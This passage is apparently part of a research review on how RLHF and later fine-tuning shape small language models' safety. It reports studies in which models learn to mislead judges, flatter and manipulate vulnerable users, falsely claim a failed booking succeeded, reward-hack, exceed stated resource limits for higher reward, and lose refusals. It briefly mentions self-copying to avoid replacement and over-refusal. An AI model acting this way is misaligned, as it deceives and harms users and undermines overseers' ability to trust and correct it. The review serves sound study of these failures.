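As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained the models with true correctness as the reward. Accuracy improved, and the models misled judges much less often.

### Was the reward or the judge at fault?

The question-answering experiments had serious faults, which Chandna, Fluri and Carroll describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* Neither reward model was given the passage, so they could score how plausible an argument sounded but could not check it. Llama's copy of the passage was cut so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

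Chandna and colleagues then reran the Chatbot Arena version with full passages, the newer Llama 3.1 and an instruction to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they went back to truncated passages and the uninformed reward but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore seems to have also depended on the older model or the prompting. They reran only this setting and used no human judges.

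*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen's team. They argued that common training software also cuts texts short, and that hiding the passage mimics the situation of real supervisors, who have no time to check a long source.

The second point has some merit, but a judge with three minutes and a passage has more information than a reward model without the passage. The question experiments therefore mainly test a faulty reward, and they don't show that ordinary RLHF would have the same effect. The human results still matter, because people who had the passage accepted 65% to 70% of the wrong answers.

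The programming experiment is better evidence about mistaken judges because its reward copied a real weakness in how people check code. However, about 30% of the problem descriptions were too long for the space allowed, and the limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. Still, the critics wrote on LessWrong that they would be somewhat surprised if this accounted for most of the effect.

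### Users who are easy to influence

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on ratings from users, rather than hired judges, can reward manipulation. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had already demonstrated this. That study used no reward model, so its results could not have come from a gap between a reward model's scores and the users' ratings.

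The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model that its developer had already trained for safety. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and the researchers then trained it with KTO on the replies that received very good or very bad ratings. Another copy of Llama simulated the users in three of the four settings. In the fourth, where users asked whether to try something harmful, the researchers used GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI.

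| Setting | What users rewarded | What the model did after training |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about a personal problem | Support for harmful wishes, such as drug use or theft | Encouraged the behaviour |
| Booking a ticket when the booking tool fails | Hearing nothing about the error | Claimed that the booking had worked |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A pleasant experience after trying it | Left out the risks |
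| Political questions | Agreement | Agreed with even extreme views |

Before training, Llama behaved well in nearly all these conversations, apart from some of the advice and a good deal of political agreement. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, developed it too.

Williams and colleagues thought it unrealistic for every user to reward encouragement of drug use, so they ran another test of the first setting in which only some users did. Short descriptions hinted that these users were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. The model learned to encourage harmful wishes in the first group and to give the others sound advice, even when the first group made up only 2% of users. The same happened when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

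Such a small group was enough because the optimum for each prompt doesn't depend on the other prompts. If the model can tell the groups apart, good feedback from 98% of users doesn't correct the answers it gives the other 2%. Making the group smaller only gives the model fewer examples to learn from.

The obvious safeguards did not work well:

- **Adding safety data.** The researchers mixed in examples from HH-RLHF and another safety dataset. Even when these made up 75% of the training data, they did not reduce the harm by much.
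- **Filtering the conversations.** GPT-4o-mini removed conversations it judged harmful before each round. The researchers tried four versions of this filter, and it often helped, but no version clearly beat the others. In the booking setting, the model stopped claiming success and instead tried to talk users out of the trip, for instance by mentioning the weather in New York.
- **Standard tests.** The harmful models often scored about the same as the original on tests of sycophancy and toxicity. With 2% gullible users, the differences disappeared. Adding safety data improved the scores while the harmful behaviour remained.

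The filter failed partly because the model could learn from borderline cases. In the therapy-like and political conversations, GPT-4o-mini removed most of the openly harmful replies, but a model trained on the milder ones that remained still wrote harmful replies consistently.

No real person rated anything in this study, and the researchers admit that the advice setting in particular was unrealistic. The study shows what training does if some users reward harm, but it doesn't measure how many users do. Hired judges are also harder to exploit individually, because the model usually knows nothing about them and can only learn tricks that work on most of them.

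### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. GPT-4o is a large model, so the case doesn't show how a small one would have responded, but it involved real users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged them to act impulsively.

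The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believed that this and several other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separated the effects of the changes. In its first statement, which Willison quotes in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

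The checks before release relied partly on the same kind of judgement. A small number of users tried the update and seemed to like it, and it generally did well on OpenAI's automatic tests, though none of them measured sycophancy specifically. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision. It completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

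OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If 2% of them were as easy to influence as the gullible users in the simulation, that would be 10 million people, but 2% would be too small a share to show up clearly in an average rating.

### Looking good and being good

One commenter, who compared the supervisors in Ajeya Cotra's 2021 proposal to a business owner who knows no law, had predicted this sort of failure. He thought such projects were by far most likely to produce a model that looked good without being good. Nobody will notice that the model is flawed if human feedback is also the only measure of success.

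Cotra accepted the point but doubted that projects using only human feedback would produce the most impressive results. She argued that researchers would be more impressed by getting non-experts to make judgements as good as an expert's.

Wen and colleagues came close to running Ajeya Cotra's sandwiching test, in which experts only check the result. Their three- and ten-minute limits created the weaker group by giving capable people too little time, an approach another commenter had suggested. They used official answers in place of experts. Approval rose, but comparison with the official answers showed that accuracy had not.

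These experiments support the commenter's claim about measurement. Approval can rise while answers stay wrong or get worse, and people who rely on approval alone may not notice, as happened at OpenAI. The experiments give less support to the wider claim that training on human feedback will generally favour appearance over truth. The choices in HH-RLHF rewarded truthfulness as well as agreement. With a reward model trained on ordinary Chatbot Arena votes, accuracy rose by 23 points once both the model and the reward model could see the passage.

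These studies don't test Cotra's hope that non-experts with better tools could match experts. Wen's judges had little help beyond a way to run programs, and Williams and colleagues' filter substituted for human judgement rather than aiding it.

### Are a small model's errors easier to catch?

There is some reason to think that people can easily notice small models' mistakes. Small models contradict themselves, invent irrelevant evidence and write programs that fail immediately. The 1-billion-parameter summariser in Huang and colleagues' replication ran its words together after over-optimisation.

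Before RLHF, when the 7-billion-parameter Llama still made clumsy errors, judges accepted 41% to 47% of its wrong answers and 30% of its wrong programs. RLHF then removed many of the signs that had given errors away, but it didn't make the model more accurate. A small model can therefore learn to make its mistakes less obvious even when it can't learn to avoid them.

Wen and colleagues tested one model size per task, so their results can't show whether a larger model's errors would have been harder to catch. Testing this would require people to check wrong answers to the same questions from models of several sizes. The result would probably vary with the type of error, since a popular misconception stated in one plain sentence is as easy to believe from a small model as from a large one.

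Feedback on a small model may be worse than feedback on a large one, even if the small model's errors are easier to catch, because it makes more of them. Suppose a small model is wrong 60% of the time and judges miss 30% of its errors, while a large model is wrong 20% of the time and judges miss 60% of its errors. If judges approve every correct answer, 31% of the small model's approved answers are wrong, compared with 13% of the large model's.

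## Whether a correction survives further training and the move to tool use

A correction learned from human feedback may not last once developers fine-tune the model on their own text or connect it to tools such as a search engine.

### Drift back toward pretraining

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) compare a tuned language model to a stretched spring. Tuning pulls the model away from the behaviour it learned in pretraining, and a little further training lets it snap back.

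Their theory treats a language model as a program for compressing text. A model that gives a passage a probability of 1/8 can store it in 3 bits, because $-\log_2(1/8) = 3$, so better prediction means better compression. Suppose that a model has learned from a large pretraining set $\mathcal{D}_1$ and a much smaller tuning set $\mathcal{D}_2$, and that a little new data then disturbs it. Ji and colleagues derive that the fit to each set worsens in inverse proportion to its size:

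$$|\mathcal{D}_1|\,\Delta_1 \approx |\mathcal{D}_2|\,\Delta_2$$

Here $|\mathcal{D}_i|$ is the size of a dataset and $\Delta_i$ is the increase in KL divergence between the model's output and that dataset. With 3 trillion tokens of pretraining text and 30 million of tuning text, the model's fit to the tuning text would worsen 100,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining text.

The derivation assumes that the model learned from all the data at once. In practice, models train on the datasets one after another, which gives the latest data more influence than their size alone would. The formula therefore predicts the direction of the drift better than its amount.

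Ji and colleagues first tested whether a model is easier to train back to an earlier state than forward to a later one. They fine-tuned Llama models of 7, 8 and 13 billion parameters on example answers and saved a copy after each third of the data. They then trained earlier copies on answers written by later ones, and later copies on answers written by earlier ones. Training backwards gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, by 0.1% to 30%. But the two directions used different texts, so the loss may have been lower because the earlier copies' answers were easier to predict.

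In the second experiment, the researchers trained Gemma-2B and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 1,000 to 10,000 good examples (either favourable film reviews or safe answers), and then on 100 to 2,000 bad ones. Scores fell quickly at first and then levelled off. Models that had seen more good examples started out better but ended up worse. This is the best evidence for a spring-like effect, because a higher starting score could explain a larger drop but not a lower final score. The bad examples directly taught the opposite behaviour, so the experiment can't show what unrelated training would do.

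Ji and colleagues compared Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters and found that the early fall was faster in larger models. It was also faster with more pretraining, which they tested using TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. A correction should therefore last longer in small models because they have few parameters, but the heavy pretraining of recent small models should make it fade sooner. Three sizes and three amounts of text are too few to say which matters more, and Ji and colleagues leave a proper measurement to future work.

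### Refusals lost after harmless fine-tuning

Most people who fine-tune a model aren't trying to make it unsafe. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how fine-tuning on harmless data affects refusals. They started with the released chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and versions they gave extra safety training on 256 or about 10,000 examples. They then fine-tuned each version on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers. The table shows how often the models gave an unsafe reply to a harmful request, as judged by GPT-4o mini.

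| Model | Before | 100 examples, all parameters | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen, as released | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 0% | 72.4% | 0.1% | 21.2% |
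| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 67.5% | 2.5% | 16.7% |

The runs in the third column took only 25 updates (five passes through 100 examples in batches of 20). Training on Dolly, another instruction set, did similar damage.

Llama's score on MMLU fell from 69% to 55% after 100 examples and to 28% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing, although Guo and colleagues describe the loss of other abilities as comparatively limited. Training all the parameters at these settings evidently did general damage. The Qwen results are cleaner evidence that refusals are especially fragile, because Qwen's MMLU score fell by less than 5 points in the run that raised its unsafe replies from 7% to 64%.

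Choosing the training examples carefully helped only a little. One theory is that safety declines because of a few unusual examples whose updates conflict with the safety training. When Guo and colleagues picked the 100 examples with the least conflict, Llama's rate of unsafe replies still exceeded 52% in every version, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples.

More safety training did not reliably lead to a bigger fall, although the spring comparison suggests it would. When all the parameters were trained, the version of each model with 256 safety examples lost more than the released version, but the version with 10,000 lost less than the one with 256.

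The fine-tuning seems to have overridden the refusals without erasing them, much as tuning had bypassed the harmful behaviour in the toxicity experiments. When Guo and colleagues decoded Llama's internal state layer by layer, the signal for a refusal was still growing towards the final layers, but the signal for a compliant answer had become stronger. When they replaced the final layer's output, at the point where the reply begins, with that of the model before fine-tuning, they restored 97% of the original lead of refusal over compliance.

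Repair took correspondingly few examples. Ten safety examples brought unsafe replies back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Scores on multiple-choice tests mostly held steady during the repair, but these tests don't measure whether the repaired models also began refusing harmless requests. The practical lesson for a small team is to fine-tune with LoRA, add some safety examples afterwards, and test refusals again.

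### Caution that lasted in agents

An agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as a file system or a database. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) found that agents mostly kept their safety training after further training for helpfulness, although Plaut had expected them to lose it as chat models do.

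He used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which one language model simulates the tools and another scores the agent from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Most of the requests are legitimate but easy to carry out harmfully. In one, a user asks to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug but doesn't say by how much. Qwen2.5-7B guessed a dose and overwrote the existing order with it, scoring 3 for helpfulness and 1 for safety.

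Plaut collected attempts at the tasks by 27 models and formed preference pairs from those whose scores differed by at least 2 points. Using DPO with LoRA, he trained four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on 72 of the tasks, first for safety and then for helpfulness, and tested them on the other 72. After safety training, Qwen2.5-7B asked the user to confirm the dose. To measure how much of the change lasted, Plaut calculated

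$$\text{persistence} = \frac{S_{\text{safety, then helpfulness}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}{S_{\text{safety only}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}$$

where $S$ is the safety score after the training named. If the score is 2.5 after safety training alone, 1.5 after helpfulness training alone and 2.34 after both, persistence is 84%. That was the average Plaut found at each of two strengths of the KL penalty, with individual results from 64% to 105%. In the reverse order, only 4% to 11% of the gain in helpfulness survived the later safety training.

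Two AI models acted as judges, and each scored only the agents trained on the other's ratings. This makes it less likely that the agents had merely learned one judge's habits.

At first sight this contradicts the work on refusals, but the three studies measured different things:

| | Ji and colleagues | Guo and colleagues | Plaut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model sizes | 0.5 to 13 billion | 7 and 8 billion | 7 to 14 billion |
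| What the model had learned | Favourable reviews or safe answers | To refuse harmful requests | To avoid doing harm with tools |
| Later training | Examples of the opposite | Everyday instructions and answers | Pairs chosen for helpfulness |
| Result | A fast fall, then a slow one | Up to 86% unsafe replies | 84% of the gain remained |

Plaut used the same two models as Guo and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, so the choice of model can't explain the difference. LoRA probably explains some of it, because Plaut used it throughout and it prevented most of the damage from 100 examples in Guo and colleagues' tests. Plaut argues that the KL penalty can't be the reason, since the safety training used the same penalty and still changed the models far more than the helpfulness training did.

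The later training data also differed. Both rounds of Plaut's training used the same tasks, so the second round kept returning to situations in which the model had learned caution. Safety and helpfulness scores were almost unrelated in his data, so the more helpful of two attempts was about equally likely to be the safer or the riskier one. The chat models were instead trained on everyday instructions, which gave them no practice at refusing and rewarded a direct answer in every example. A refusal also depends heavily on how the reply begins, and a few updates may easily change that opening.

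A simpler explanation is that Plaut's helpfulness training had little effect of any kind. Helpfulness rose only slightly in the second round, and although Plaut doubts this explanation, he has not ruled it out. The two kinds of safety also need separate tests, because refusing a request to send firefighters to a fire could be the most dangerous response. To settle the question, researchers would have to fine-tune the cautious agents on everyday instructions and then test both their refusals and their tool use.

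### Good answers in chat, bad actions with tools

Plaut had to add the safety training himself, because all 19 open models he tested scored poorly for safety on his tasks. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, their averages ranged from 1.2 to 1.8 out of 3, compared with 2.6 for GPT-5. They usually acted at the first opportunity without finding out more. The four models he went on to train had already had safety training from their developers, but it evidently hadn't prepared them for these tasks. Lack of ability can't be the whole reason for their low scores, since a modest amount of preference tuning made them more careful.

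Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, give reasons to expect such a gap. Many safety tests consist of a short description of a situation and a question about what the model would do, such as whether it would secretly copy itself to avoid being replaced. A real agent would learn of its replacement from an email about a software update, among lunch plans and a fire-safety policy, and nobody would point out that it had a decision to make. It would also issue commands, see their results and continue from there, rather than choose from two or three answers. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young think that training on chat replies has the same weakness as testing on them. They describe their case as preliminary and the question as empirical.

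The clearest example comes from a large model. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning in the company's production training environments then misbehaved more widely. After RLHF on chat prompts, it behaved well in chat but still misbehaved in agentic tasks. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, cite the study as evidence that narrow training can cause broad misbehaviour in realistic conditions. Because the model was large, the result doesn't show how often this would happen at a few billion parameters.

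Closer evidence comes from models that learned to use a search engine. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) used PPO and GRPO to train chat versions of Llama (3 billion parameters) and Qwen (7, 14 and 32 billion). The models were rewarded for correct answers to factual questions and could search for those answers. None of the training questions was harmful.

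When the researchers then made harmful requests, the models refused about as firmly as the originals, scoring within a point of them. Qwen often searched for something harmless instead, such as the legal consequences of money laundering. But the 3-billion-parameter Llama sent harmful searches in 57% of cases when it had access to the web, so a verbal refusal did not guarantee harmless searches. Under deliberate attempts to get round the safeguards, the safety score for searches was up to about 70% lower than that of the original models.

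Yang and colleagues think the reward caused this, because a search that closely repeats the question tends to find the answer, and repeating a harmful request produces a harmful search. They identified a direction in the model's internal numbers associated with harmful searches and lowered the reward whenever a search moved in that direction. Within 200 training steps, searches were as safe as the original model's, with no loss of accuracy on factual questions. An AI judge scored safety, but its scores correlated well with human ratings on a sample of 100 requests.

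### When breaking the rules earns more

The search reward did not measure safety. Even a reward that measures the quality of the work perfectly can teach a model to break the rules if it doesn't account for how the model did the work. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, built tasks of this kind for Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. In one task, the model had to complete computing jobs and could send some of them to an outside service, up to a stated limit. Nothing stopped it from exceeding the limit, and doing so earned a higher reward than any permitted strategy could.

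Shen trained one copy with GRPO on the task reward alone. Another copy received

$$R_{\text{task}}(\tau) - \lambda\, I(\tau)$$

where $\tau$ is the full record of what the model did, $I(\tau)$ is 1 if it broke a rule at any point and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty, here 1. The penalty has to exceed what the violation earns. If the best permitted result is worth 0.70 and the best forbidden one 0.95, any $\lambda$ above 0.25 makes obedience the better strategy.

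| | Before training | Task reward only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the limit and gained by it | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Broke the limit at all | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Finished the task within the limit | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Share of work done, strict limit | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Share of work done, higher limit | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

On one task, the model trained with the penalty made 9 outside requests under the strict limit and 17 when the instructions allowed more, so it had not simply learned to avoid them. Each percentage comes from 48 attempts, so even a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of about 6%.

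Even when only a quarter of the training tasks rewarded rule-breaking, 98% of attempts on the outside-service task were profitable violations after 128 updates. Adding the penalty after a model had learned to break the rules undid only part of the damage, which is a reason to include it from the start.

Some of the correction carried over to other tasks. Shen tested the models on preparing a release while the rules for evidence and approval changed partway through. The model trained with the penalty finished 89% of these tasks without a violation, compared with 53% for the model trained on the task reward alone. The transfer from software validation to resource allocation was weaker, with profitable violations falling from 45% to 27%.

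Shen designed every conflict so that breaking a rule would help the model, so the percentages don't estimate how often models break rules in ordinary use. He tested only one model size and leaves open whether larger models would learn more violations. The correction came from a program that recorded every step. People who compared only the finished work would probably have preferred the copy that broke the limit, because it had done more. Human feedback on agents therefore has to cover the steps as well as the result, which takes far more reading than comparing two chat replies.

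### Shaping behaviour during pretraining

If later training tends to pull a model back toward what it learned in pretraining, one answer is to change the pretraining. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) argue that tuning can discourage harmful behaviour but can't make a model forget it. They trained SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, on pretraining text they had altered in several ways.

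First, they trained a classifier on 10,000 examples labelled by GPT-4 and used it to filter 600 billion tokens. They had a language model rewrite much of the harmful text with an explanation of the harm, instead of discarding it all. For instance, a web page of postcards of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. They also turned the worst passages into dialogues in which an assistant declines a harmful request, and into articles that draw a moral lesson. Finally, they marked harmful passages with a special tag, so that SafeLM can avoid continuations that make the tag more likely when it generates text.

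Together these measures reduced the success rate of attempts to get harmful output from 38.8% to 8.4%. Standard benchmark scores did not fall, but the model refused somewhat more harmless requests. The tag also guides the model's choice of words during use, so the improvement may not come from the training text alone. Maini and colleagues report that when they taught a model the tag only in later fine-tuning, its effect did not survive further harmless fine-tuning, which supports their view that the timing matters.

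Tice and colleagues made a narrower change, to the training text about AI. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. By the $6ND$ rule, each model took about 7% of the compute used for the largest GPT-3. They gave two of the models additional synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions and behaved either well or badly. They filtered most text about AI out of the data for one of the other two. The table shows how often each model, before any later tuning, chose the worse of two actions for an AI, such as deceiving its developers.

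| Change to the pretraining text | Questions matched by synthetic documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| AI systems behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| AI systems behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

The first column comes close to testing the model on its training material, because each question had about 2,800 documents about similar situations. The second is more convincing, because none of the documents were written for those questions. However, the same AI model wrote all the questions, so the good answers may have shared a recognisable style.

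All four models then went through identical supervised fine-tuning and DPO, following the recipe for Olmo 3. When the prompt asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the worse action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on unchanged text, so tuning did not close the gap. This was a weak test of tuning, though, because the safety examples mostly concerned toxicity and dangerous requests, while the questions were about deception and the pursuit of power. Oddly, after tuning, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI also did better than the one trained on unchanged text.

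Average ability across seven benchmarks fell by 2 to 4 points. A small team would not have to pretrain a model from scratch, because Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding the documents in an extra billion tokens at the end, less than 0.2% of the original training. After tuning, that model chose the worse action 15% of the time, compared with 13% for the model trained on such documents throughout.

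The effect also lasted through harmless further training, but it did not protect the model when the researchers fine-tuned it on examples of unsafe behavior in a narrow area, which can make a model misbehave more widely. They trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

The models that Tice and colleagues tested were not capable enough to work as agents. The researchers asked them questions that briefly described a situation and offered two actions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young consider this kind of test a poor guide to what an agent will do. A developer who wanted a careful agent would still have to test the model with its tools.
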